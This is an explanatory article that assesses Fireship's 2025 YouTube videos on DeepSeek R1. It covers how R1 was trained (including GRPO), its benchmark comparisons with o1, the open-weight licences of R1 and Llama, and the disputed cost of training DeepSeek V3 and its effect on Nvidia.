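# Fireship on DeepSeek, open-weight models and the US–China AI race

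## Fireship and its videos on DeepSeek

Fireship is the YouTube channel of Jeff Delaney, an American software developer who makes short, fast and sardonic videos for programmers. It has about 4.3 million subscribers. In January and February 2025, Delaney made five videos about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its new model, R1, was free to download and did about as well on published tests as o1, which was then the best publicly available model for hard problems from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Delaney told viewers that free models had caught up with closed ones, that DeepSeek had managed this very cheaply, and that OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had reason to worry.

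### The channel and its money

Delaney wanted to be a pilot and worked as an accountant before teaching himself web development, as Honeypot's film *Meet Jeff Delaney* (2023) recounts. He also has a little experience of training models. He used to enter contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete on machine-learning problems, until he ran out of time for them, according to the podcast notes in CodingCat.dev's *Fireship.io*. He started the channel in 2017 with tutorials on Angular and Firebase, two Google products for building web applications. The name Fireship dates from 2019, according to Prometheus Root, a website that recommends the channel to people learning about AI.

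Most programmers know Delaney for "100 Seconds of Code", a series that introduces a language or tool in under two minutes. In his news series, The Code Report, he says the date near the start ("It is January 21st, 2025, and you're watching The Code Report"), so those episodes are easy to date.

CreatorDB's *Fireship* (2026) lists the channel at 4.24 million YouTube subscribers on 25 July 2026. LunarCrush, which tracks social media, put it at 4.1 million around the start of 2026, up 12% in a year, which implies about 3.7 million in early 2025, when the DeepSeek videos came out. Single episodes reach a good share of these subscribers. LunarCrush counted 1.9 million engagements for Delaney's video of 3 January 2025 on the year's technology trends.

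Electrify Video Partners has been an outside investor in Delaney's business since 2024. Three executives from television and private equity founded the London company in 2021 to buy into YouTube channels, mostly educational ones. Its backer is the private equity fund Capital D, according to Tubefilter's *Electrify raises $85 million to invest in long-form YouTube content* (2023). In its general terms, Electrify tells creators that it typically takes a majority stake, that they remain the creative lead, and that its own commercial team runs sponsorships from briefing and approvals through to delivery. Electrify's entry for Fireship gives the year of the investment but no percentage, so it doesn't show whether the deal follows that pattern.

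The sponsors are easier to see, because Delaney reads their advertisements aloud. Brilliant, which sells interactive courses, sponsored the first DeepSeek video, in which Delaney recommended its course on how large language models work. The second video has no sponsor's advertisement, and in the third he promotes his own paid courses. Other videos from 2025 carried advertisements for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and for AI coding tools from companies such as JetBrains and Sentry. Brilliant doesn't sell a rival to R1, so there is no obvious conflict of interest in Delaney's coverage of DeepSeek. There may be a milder one, since a course on language models sells better when people are excited about them.

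### The vocabulary

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a large language model is essentially a huge collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up 404 gigabytes in the form Delaney's viewers could download. The small version he ran on his own computer has 7 billion parameters and takes up 4.7 gigabytes. Both use between 0.6 and 0.7 bytes per parameter, so a programmer can estimate from the parameter count whether a model will fit on a given machine.

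R1 and o1 are reasoning models, meaning their developers trained them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Delaney, like many people, calls this a chain of thought. When he gives R1 a maths problem, the working appears on screen before the solution. He recommends such models for advanced maths, puzzles and code that needs planning, and advises viewers to keep their prompts short because the model works through the steps on its own.

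Developers have two main ways of teaching a model to do this. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it worked examples, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, they let it try, score the attempts and adjust it towards the ones that score well. Delaney gives a decent short account of DeepSeek's version, in which the model produces several answers to each problem and learns from how they score as a group. For maths problems, a simple rule can check the final answer, so the scoring needs no human judge. Delaney wrongly tells viewers that R1 uses no supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek used both methods, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains.

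Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer might collect a strong model's answers to many thousands of questions and fine-tune a small model to imitate them. DeepSeek made the small versions of R1 this way, using R1's own answers, and OpenAI soon accused the company of using ChatGPT's answers too.

Delaney calls R1 "free and open-source" because DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use a work commercially. In the strict sense, R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run the model privately or modify it. An open-source model, strictly defined, comes with enough code and information about its data for outsiders to study and rebuild it, though researchers still argue about how much disclosure that takes. James Landay, a computer scientist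 at Stanford, complained to Scientific American that people constantly confuse the two terms.

### Five videos in about two weeks

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 with a technical report. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* identifies that report as the source of the company's famously low cost figure. V3 entered Fireship's coverage a month later through that figure. A partial list of the channel's videos on thereflex.nl includes none about V3 itself, but the list goes back only to January 2025 and omits two of the DeepSeek videos, so it can't establish whether Fireship made one.

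DeepSeek then released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The next day, Delaney published a video titled "This free Chinese AI just crushed OpenAI's $200 o1 model"; the full transcript is on VoiceTube (2025), a site for people learning English. He argued that DeepSeek had given away something as good as the model he was "stupidly paying $200 a month for". Most of the video explains where to find R1, which size to download and how to prompt it.

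The stock market didn't react until the following Monday, 27 January, six days after Delaney's first video. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a morning newsletter from the business magazine Fortune, described that day's losses, which included Nvidia's. Delaney had noticed a good free tool before most investors did, but his video can hardly be called a forecast, because he didn't mention Nvidia, share prices or what R1 had cost to train.

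He covered the financial story the day it happened, in "Big Tech in panic mode... Did DeepSeek R1 just pop the AI bubble". He argues that the AI boom depends on the technology being hard and needing thousands of chips, and that a model made for less than $10 million had just shown otherwise (GoTranscript, *DeepSeek R1 Disrupts Big Tech and Shocks Wall Street (Full Transcript)*, 2025).

"I built a DeepSeek R1 powered VS Code extension" is a tutorial, and Delaney gives no date in it. Its description, which the bookmark collection *AI/ML* reproduces, links back to both January videos, so it came out after them. His thesis is that a programmer can cancel the $200 subscription and run R1 at home. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's website, he warns in GoTranscript's *Build AI-Powered VS Code Extension with DeepSeek R1 (Full Transcript)*, agrees to send prompts and keystrokes to China, whereas a model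 on one's own machine needs no internet connection. He installs Ollama, a program that downloads and runs open-weight models, and then writes a small chat window inside VS Code, Microsoft's popular code editor. The extension passes each question to the model through Ollama and prints the answer as it arrives. Delaney stresses how easy this is. A programmer who followed along, hchiam, in *test-deepseek-vscode-extension*, found that getting it to run took more than copying the code. (hchiam also places the video on Beyond Fireship, Delaney's second channel.)

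The next video was "DeepSeek stole our tech... says OpenAI", a title that attributes the accusation to OpenAI without endorsing it. Fortune (2025) reported the distillation accusation on 29 January, so the video dates from about then or shortly after. Going by the channel's description, Delaney's point was that OpenAI and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, were accusing DeepSeek of theft just as another Chinese company, Alibaba, released a strong model of its own, Qwen 2.5.

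"OpenAI o3 tries to curb stomp DeepSeek" was the last video in the run and came out in early February. By then OpenAI had released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and Deep Research, a feature that searches the web and writes reports. Delaney presented the two as OpenAI's counterattack, while governments were starting to ban DeepSeek.

After that, he mostly used DeepSeek as a point of comparison. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 with R1 in a February 2025 video, and he mentioned DeepSeek again in his March video on OpenAI's image generator.

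### Hype, scores and vibes

Delaney opens the 21 January video by dividing the tech world into pessimists and optimists. The pessimists think AI is overhyped and stopped improving with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The optimists expect a superintelligence that will take humanity into the singularity, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for a point when technological change becomes explosive. Delaney says nobody knows who is right, but "pessimists sound smart, while optimists make money".

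He plainly would like to be optimistic about AI, but is put off because that has meant trusting "hype jedis like Sam Altman", OpenAI's chief executive, and companies that don't release their models. He can download R1 and read its reasoning, which lets him be hopeful without taking Altman's word.

So he isn't really a sceptic about the technology. Even on 27 January, when he calls the industry a "grift" and a bubble, he greatly admires R1. He ends by saying that he's done with AI hype and looks forward to brain chips and artificial meat printers instead.

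He also distrusts test scores. He says viewers "should never trust benchmarks" and gives the example of Epoch AI, a research group that had only just disclosed that OpenAI funded its maths benchmark. He prefers to "go off of vibes", meaning that he tries the model and sees how it feels. This is sensible enough for a programmer choosing a tool. But he takes his main claim, that R1 is on par with o1, from benchmark results, moments before he tells viewers to ignore benchmarks. He then tries the 7-billion-parameter version on screen, which is about a hundredth the size of the full model. In the VS Code tutorial he asks that same small version for a binary search, a textbook exercise, and gets an acceptable answer. Neither trial could show whether the full R1 matched o1, and the benchmarks, despite their faults, were better evidence on that question.

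### Reading the jokes and the transcripts

In The Code Report, Delaney often mixes facts and jokes in the same sentence and rarely says which is which. He does so once in the 27 January video, when he compares R1 to Sputnik, says that America responded by filming a man on the moon in Nevada, and then adds that he is joking. A fairly reliable way to identify a joke is to remove the line and see whether the argument still stands. Removing the line about ChatGPT attending someone's court-ordered driving course doesn't affect the argument, but the case against Nvidia depends on the figure of less than $10 million, so that figure is a factual claim that needs checking.

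Some of Delaney's jokes also make factual claims. He says that R1 passes his test as long as nobody asks it what happened on 15 April 1989, the day the reformist politician Hu Yaobang died, which set off the Tiananmen Square protests. The joke relies on the claim that the model avoids topics the Chinese government censors. His remark, also on 27 January, that OpenAI "had the answers in advance" in maths is harder to classify. Six days earlier he had said only that OpenAI funded the people who made a maths test, and that this felt like a conflict of interest. The later charge is much more serious, and funding alone doesn't establish it.

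The transcripts come from third-party sites, VoiceTube and GoTranscript, and add their own errors. In the first, "Epic AI" should be Epoch AI. In the second, "CloudSonic" is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet, and "Hanyuan 3D" is Hunyuan3D, which comes from the Chinese company Tencent, not DeepSeek. In the third, R1 is on a par with "OpenAI's R1", where Delaney must mean o1. Words are also missing in places, as in a sentence about Altman and AI hype that breaks off halfway.

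Machine-written summaries are worse. One of them, *DeepSeek stole our tech... says OpenAI* (2025), says DeepSeek is suspected of "sending keystrokes to China instead of using CUDA". CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so the summary has evidently mixed a point about privacy with one about engineering. *OpenAI o3 tries to curb stomp DeepSeek* (2025) credits Deep Research to OpenAI in one paragraph and to DeepSeek in another. The channel's own descriptions are a safer guide to those two videos.

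## What was open about R1 and Llama

On 21 January 2025, Delaney correctly said that R1 was free to download and MIT licensed, but calling it "open source" was too generous. DeepSeek published the finished model and explained its methods in some detail, but withheld most of what an outsider would need to rebuild R1.

### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

DeepSeek put the weights of R1 online, as well as those of its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, and six smaller models. It also released code for running them, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them.

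Although R1 is free, running the full model takes substantial hardware. The sample commands in the paper use 16 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Anyone without that kind of hardware could use DeepSeek's website or pay to use the model through the company's programming interface. *DeepSeek releases R1, R1-Zero, and six smaller distilled models* gives the standard price as $0.55 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $2.19 per million output tokens.

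R1's MIT licence allows almost any use, as long as copies keep the copyright notice. It also covers R1's answers, so developers may use them to train other models. DeepSeek's terms for the earlier V3 were stricter. A poster in the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* points out that V3's code was under the MIT licence but the model was under DeepSeek's own terms, and adds that an MIT licence doesn't by itself make R1 open source under the Open Source AI Definition. R1 was also more open than o1 in that DeepSeek showed its reasoning steps, while OpenAI hid o1's, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes.

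The biggest omission is the training data. R1 starts from V3-Base, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues describe this data only in general terms. They say they are releasing the data for the later training "at xxx", an unfilled placeholder. The version that Nature published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, offers data samples and prompts.

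DeepSeek also kept its full training code private. It later released some parts of its infrastructure, including fast routines for matrix arithmetic and communication between chips, and moved V3 to the MIT licence, as a later post in the same thread notes. An engineer could use those parts to build a training system but would still have to write the program that turns V3-Base into R1.

Even so, DeepSeek disclosed a lot for a company with a model this strong. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-hosting company Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, called it "a very welcome precedent" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

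### R1 did use worked examples

Delaney's claim that R1 involved no supervised fine-tuning is true of R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked the maths answers and ran the code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its working in a marked section before the answer. After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school maths competition.

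However, R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek made R1 to fix these problems. It wrote in the January abstract, quoted in *On DeepSeek's r1*, that R1 used "cold-start data before RL". Cold-start data means worked examples, so the correction was available in the paper Delaney was describing.

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, again starting from V3-Base:

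1. It fine-tuned the model on a small set of worked solutions. To make these, it had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the correct, readable answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, and V3 then rewrote others to match. The AIME score after this stage was only 59.0%.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The score rose to 74.0%.
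3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the lot. This version scored 78.1%.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, it added general requests, which other models scored for helpfulness and safety. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

The extra training stages raised R1's AIME score just two points above R1-Zero's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8% and R1 71.5%. The big gain was on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to general instructions. R1 scored 87.6 on it and R1-Zero 24.7. So Delaney reasonably explained why R1 was good at maths, but he left out the stages that made it pleasant to use.

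The worked examples also gave R1's visible reasoning much of its chatty first-person style. Guo and colleagues say they chose this style because users prefer it, and admit that it may lead people to trust the model too much.

Delaney also says that R1 "pulls itself up by its own bootstraps", but R1 benefited a good deal from starting with V3-Base, which had already been trained on many maths and code solutions. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

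### How the group scoring works

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Delaney's sketch of it is right as far as it goes, but the important word is "relative". GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, and the result is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, which measures their spread, is about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

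(These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version gives +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, lists this choice among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.)

A correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is rare. If only one answer in a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, is right, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The starting model therefore matters a great deal. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, explains that DeepSeek needed a base model that was already a decent guesser.

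Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. DeepSeek capped how much the model could gain from a single update and added a small penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO, the older standard method, is that it saves memory and tuning effort. PPO usually needs a second network about as large as the model itself to estimate how well an answer is going, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO once the researchers had tuned it carefully.

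Neither the formula nor the reward checks the reasoning. If an answer is right, GRPO gives every token in it the same credit, including those in mistaken steps. Kambhampati therefore doubts that users can learn much from the visible working about how the model reached its answer. Delaney treats that working as a reason to trust R1 more than a closed model. It is useful for spotting mistakes, but it isn't a reliable record of the model's internal computation.

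### The model on Delaney's computer

The 7-billion-parameter download in the video is a different model from R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model from Alibaba, on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. It used no reinforcement learning on its small models. DeepSeek therefore used only worked examples to train the model Delaney ran, whereas the model he described to viewers was trained without them.

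This table gives the scores Guo and colleagues report. The first two tests are competition maths, the third is science, and the last two are programming contests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| OpenAI o1 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 63.4 | 2061 |
| Small R1 (32 billion) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
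| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |
| Small R1 (7 billion) | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The 7-billion-parameter version does remarkably well for its size on MATH-500, scoring within five points of the full R1. But it is 28 points behind on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, which matters to an audience of programmers. Delaney later connected this version to his code editor. His advice to choose the 32-billion-parameter version for performance similar to o1-mini's was good, since that model beats o1-mini on four of the five tests.

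Training a smaller model on R1's answers also worked better than training it with reinforcement learning, as R1 had been. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME after DeepSeek put it through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the version trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%.

Delaney was also right that the full R1 was on par with o1, but his claim that it was ahead in maths and software engineering rests on tiny margins. R1 led by 0.6 points on AIME and by 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while o1 led by more than eight points on Aider's coding test. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it couldn't easily use o1 from mainland China, so the two models weren't tested side by side. On AIME 2025, a competition held after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1's score is good evidence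 that it hadn't simply memorised old problems, but the result doesn't support the word "crushed" in the video's title.

### Llama's licence and Meta's retreat

Before DeepSeek, Delaney's favourite open model came from Meta. In The Code Report on 24 July 2024, he called Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, "arguably open source". He described R1 less carefully six months later, though R1 had the freer licence. An online repost of what appears to be the same Llama script ends with Delaney calling Meta the only big tech company "keeping it real" in AI, though he suspected an evil ulterior motive. He covered Meta again in April 2025, when it released Llama 4, and in June, when Mark Zuckerberg was setting up a new AI laboratory.

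Anyone can download Llama's weights, but Meta attaches conditions that the MIT licence doesn't have. Under the Llama 3.1 Community License, a company that already had more than 700 million monthly users at the model's release must ask Meta for permission. Developers who distribute the model have to display the words "Built with Llama" and avoid the uses Meta forbids. Two of DeepSeek's six small models are built on Llama, so these terms also matter to some users of R1.

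Meta had at least relaxed one rule with Llama 3.1, whose licence allows the use of the model's answers to improve other models. Earlier Llama licences restricted this. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison was pleased with the change, though he noted that researchers had mostly ignored the restriction anyway.

Meta was no more forthcoming than DeepSeek about its training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta said it trained Llama 4 on public and licensed data, public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and conversations with its Meta AI assistant. This list of categories isn't detailed enough for anyone to rebuild Llama.

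Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, before release because it performed poorly. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) say in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Llama 4's failure drove Zuckerberg to rebuild Meta's whole AI organisation. He put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory.

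In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg promised superintelligence "that empowers everyone". But Meta's Muse Spark model is closed, and the company sells access to it. Alan Shimel, in Techstrong TV's *Zuckerberg's Superintelligence Pitch, the DevOps AI Reckoning, and Cloud Native's Quiet Comeback*, sees a contradiction and argues that Meta gave Llama away in 2023 because it was behind. Shimel's explanation fits the ulterior motive that Delaney suspected.

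As of late 2026, Meta has not released the weights of Muse Spark, but it hasn't given up on open weights entirely. That year it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence about as permissive as MIT. Willison (2026) welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

### Should viewers never trust benchmarks?

Delaney warned viewers about benchmarks in both the Llama 3.1 and R1 videos. His example in January 2025 was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that OpenAI paid for and Epoch AI commissioned from more than 70 mathematicians. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that OpenAI could see nearly all the problems and solutions, while Epoch kept back 50 for independent testing. The two organisations agreed verbally that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material.

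Delaney's first comment, that the funding looked like a conflict of interest, was therefore fair. In his separate video of 27 January, which GoTranscript transcribed, he went further, saying that OpenAI already had the answers. OpenAI did have most of them, but the remark goes too far as an accusation of cheating, because there is no public proof that OpenAI trained on them. But a verbal promise is weak protection for a test whose results attract so much publicity, and Epoch should have disclosed the arrangement from the start.

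The score is doubtful. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Epoch couldn't reproduce the figure, and that no model had reached 25% in Epoch's own tests by September 2025. GPT-5 came closest, with 24.83%. Training on the answers could explain the gap, but so could a different version of o3 or more computing time per problem. Even so, AI's progress in maths was not all hype. Writing about AI's part in the subject in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) calls 2026 "perhaps the most dramatic year in the history of mathematics since Euclid".

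The Llama 4 affair is more awkward for Delaney, because it involves something close to his own method. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which they prefer. It basically collects vibes from a large number of people. At launch, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick and credited it to an "experimental chat version". LMArena then explained that Meta had customised this model to optimise for human preference and should have made that clearer. Willison (2025) quotes both statements. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that earned the score.

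Meta had also tested models privately on LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4. LMArena let a few large companies test many versions and publish only the best result. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of 27 will tend to look better than it is. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site. They disclose this, and their argument about picking the best score doesn't depend on where they work.

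In an interview that Willison quotes, Zuckerberg responded that such tests are skewed towards things ordinary people don't do, and that Meta prefers to go by what users of its own products value. He has a point, but Meta had willingly advertised the score.

Meta had tuned the version of Maverick it entered on LMArena to make a good impression, so judging by impressions wouldn't have protected anyone. Because Meta had also published Maverick's weights, LMArena could add the downloadable version to the site and let people vote on the model they would actually get.

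## The training cost and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Delaney's video of 27 January 2025 depends on R1's training cost, which was much harder to check than the model's quality, since anyone could download R1 and test it. He was right that DeepSeek's final training runs cost less than $10 million. That didn't mean the world would need fewer chips, and by late 2026 Nvidia was taking in more than $100 billion a quarter.

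### The argument without the jokes

In GoTranscript's transcript, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. R1 is at least as good as the best closed models.
2. It cost less than $10 million and was the side project of a hedge fund.
3. Someone has run the full model on a few Apple M2 Ultras, the chips in some of Apple's expensive desktop computers.
4. It is free to download.
5. The AI boom depends on AI being hard and taking thousands of GPUs.
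6. So the case for buying all those chips has collapsed, and the bubble has burst.

Delaney states nearly all of this directly, though he also asks how anyone investing billions in AI will now make money. He is presumably being sarcastic when he says the hedge fund's only goal is "to create long-term social value", and the argument doesn't depend on that remark. R1's benchmark scores support the first premise well enough, so most of the dispute is about cost and hardware.

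### Where the $6 million comes from

DeepSeek had published no cost for R1 when Delaney made the video. The figure in the news was for V3, the base model, and it comes from a simple multiplication in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 GPU hours, so the full 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million. Two shorter stages, one to extend the length of text V3 could handle and one for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

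2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The extra cost of turning V3 into R1 came out only in September 2025, with the Nature paper, as Scientific American reported. According to the updated version of *DeepSeek-R1*, 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Together, the two papers give these costs:

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
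| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making R1's worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

So Delaney's "less than $10 million" was a safe figure. The $294,000 for the last three stages is easy to mistake for the cost of the whole model. The subheading of the Scientific American article makes this mistake, although the article adds the cost of V3, about $6 million.

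Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost of V3. Epoch AI found this implausible and checked the figure with a standard rule of thumb, that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, made up largely of many small sub-networks, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In theory, DeepSeek's chips could have done more than four times as much in the 55 days the run lasted, so Epoch considered V3's cost surprisingly high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to estimate about 2.5 million GPU hours, roughly 10% below DeepSeek's number.

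Much of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, the same training would have needed about 18 times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek also did many of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but use less memory and are faster to process.

Epoch's estimate for R1 was less accurate. Before DeepSeek published the cost of the additional training, Epoch estimated it at about $1 million, more than three times the real amount. This was partly because Epoch assumed that the model wrote far more answers at each training step than it did.

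### What the $6 million leaves out

DeepSeek never claimed that $5.576 million was the cost of developing V3. In its technical report, it says the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also omits salaries, and because it is based on an assumed rental price for the chips, it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for them. The R1 figure likewise excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older A100 chips.

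In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. They believe the company has access to around 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shares these with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

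The two sets of figures are compatible. DeepSeek calculated the cost of renting 2,048 chips for about two months, while Patel and colleagues estimated the cost of buying and running a fleet about 25 times as large. Their estimate works out at roughly $32,000 per chip, servers included, so the cluster that trained V3 would have cost around $65 million to buy. A company that already knew what to do could perhaps repeat DeepSeek's final runs for $6 million, but working that out took years of experiments and many more chips.

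The billion-dollar estimate is also much less certain. It comes from outsiders, and at least one of their inferences looks wrong. They argue that DeepSeek did not disclose how much computing R1 took because the figure would reveal more GPUs than its account suggested. But the figure DeepSeek later published, 512 chips for less than 12 days plus a little for the worked examples, would have done little to undermine that account.

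Patel and colleagues are more convincing when they reject the phrase "side project", which Delaney uses and which makes DeepSeek sound like a small, casual effort. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021 and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 to pursue AI in earnest. By January 2025, DeepSeek had about 150 employees and was allegedly offering promising recruits more than $1.3 million.

Comparisons with American companies were often flawed too. Nusca's Fortune newsletter put DeepSeek's figure at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent to develop o1, which compares the rental cost of training one model with the development budget of another. In his *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen objected to this kind of comparison, but he wrongly said that DeepSeek's figure omits the fine-tuning after the main run, which the table lists at $10,000.

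GPU hours allow a fairer comparison. Meta's Llama 3.1, the 405-billion-parameter model Delaney had praised the year before, took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many as V3 took, on slightly better chips, and Llama 3.1 was no better than V3. DeepSeek was therefore much more efficient than Meta. Its lead over OpenAI is harder to establish because OpenAI doesn't publish such figures for its closed models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, from August 2025, at 2.1 million H100 hours, which is less than V3 took. But gpt-oss is a smaller and later model, and Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about fourfold every year. V3 was a very good result that continued this existing trend.

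### Could a few Apple computers do the job?

Delaney's claim about the M2 Ultras is plausible, at least for a compressed copy of R1. An M2 Ultra computer can have up to 192 gigabytes of memory, so three can hold the 404-gigabyte download. They need enough memory for all 671 billion parameters, but the mixture-of-experts design means they only have to calculate with 37 billion at a time. TechPowerUp reported that enthusiasts had got DeepSeek's model working on Mac minis and gaming cards, and argued that companies might move away from the big cloud providers as a result.

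This lets one person run a private copy of R1, though slowly, but it isn't enough hardware to train such a model. A single H800 would have needed about 318 years to train V3, and an M2 Ultra is much slower than an H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia chips, so it too needed the thousands of GPUs that Delaney says the boom depends on.

Serving a model to the public also takes a lot of hardware. By late January, according to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek had more daily traffic than Claude or Gemini. Each conversation takes up its own working memory, which grows as the conversation gets longer, and reasoning models write a lot before they answer. DeepSeek had found a way to compress this memory by about 93%, but a company with millions of users still needs data centres full of chips. Because R1 was free, it attracted more users, and serving them took more chips.

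The low price was a more serious problem for OpenAI. It charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times DeepSeek's price for R1. Epoch attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's profit margin and thought DeepSeek was charging close to cost. So Delaney had a good point about the companies that sell models. But a customer who switches from o1 to R1 still needs hardware to run it, so cheap models can cut into OpenAI's profits without hurting Nvidia.

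R1 was also not the first cheap reasoning model. Google had released Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking a month earlier without causing a panic. Patel and colleagues say Google's model cost less than R1 and scored higher on the three benchmarks Google published.

### CUDA, drivers and networking

Delaney says Nvidia has had "basically a monopoly" on AI training for a decade because it has better Linux drivers than its rival AMD, most machine-learning software relies on CUDA, and Nvidia can connect huge numbers of GPUs. The claim about drivers is debatable, since Linux users have complained about Nvidia's for years. He is right about CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's chips, so a company that changes supplier may have to rewrite and retune a lot of code. "Monopoly" is a slight overstatement, because Google trains its models on its own chips.

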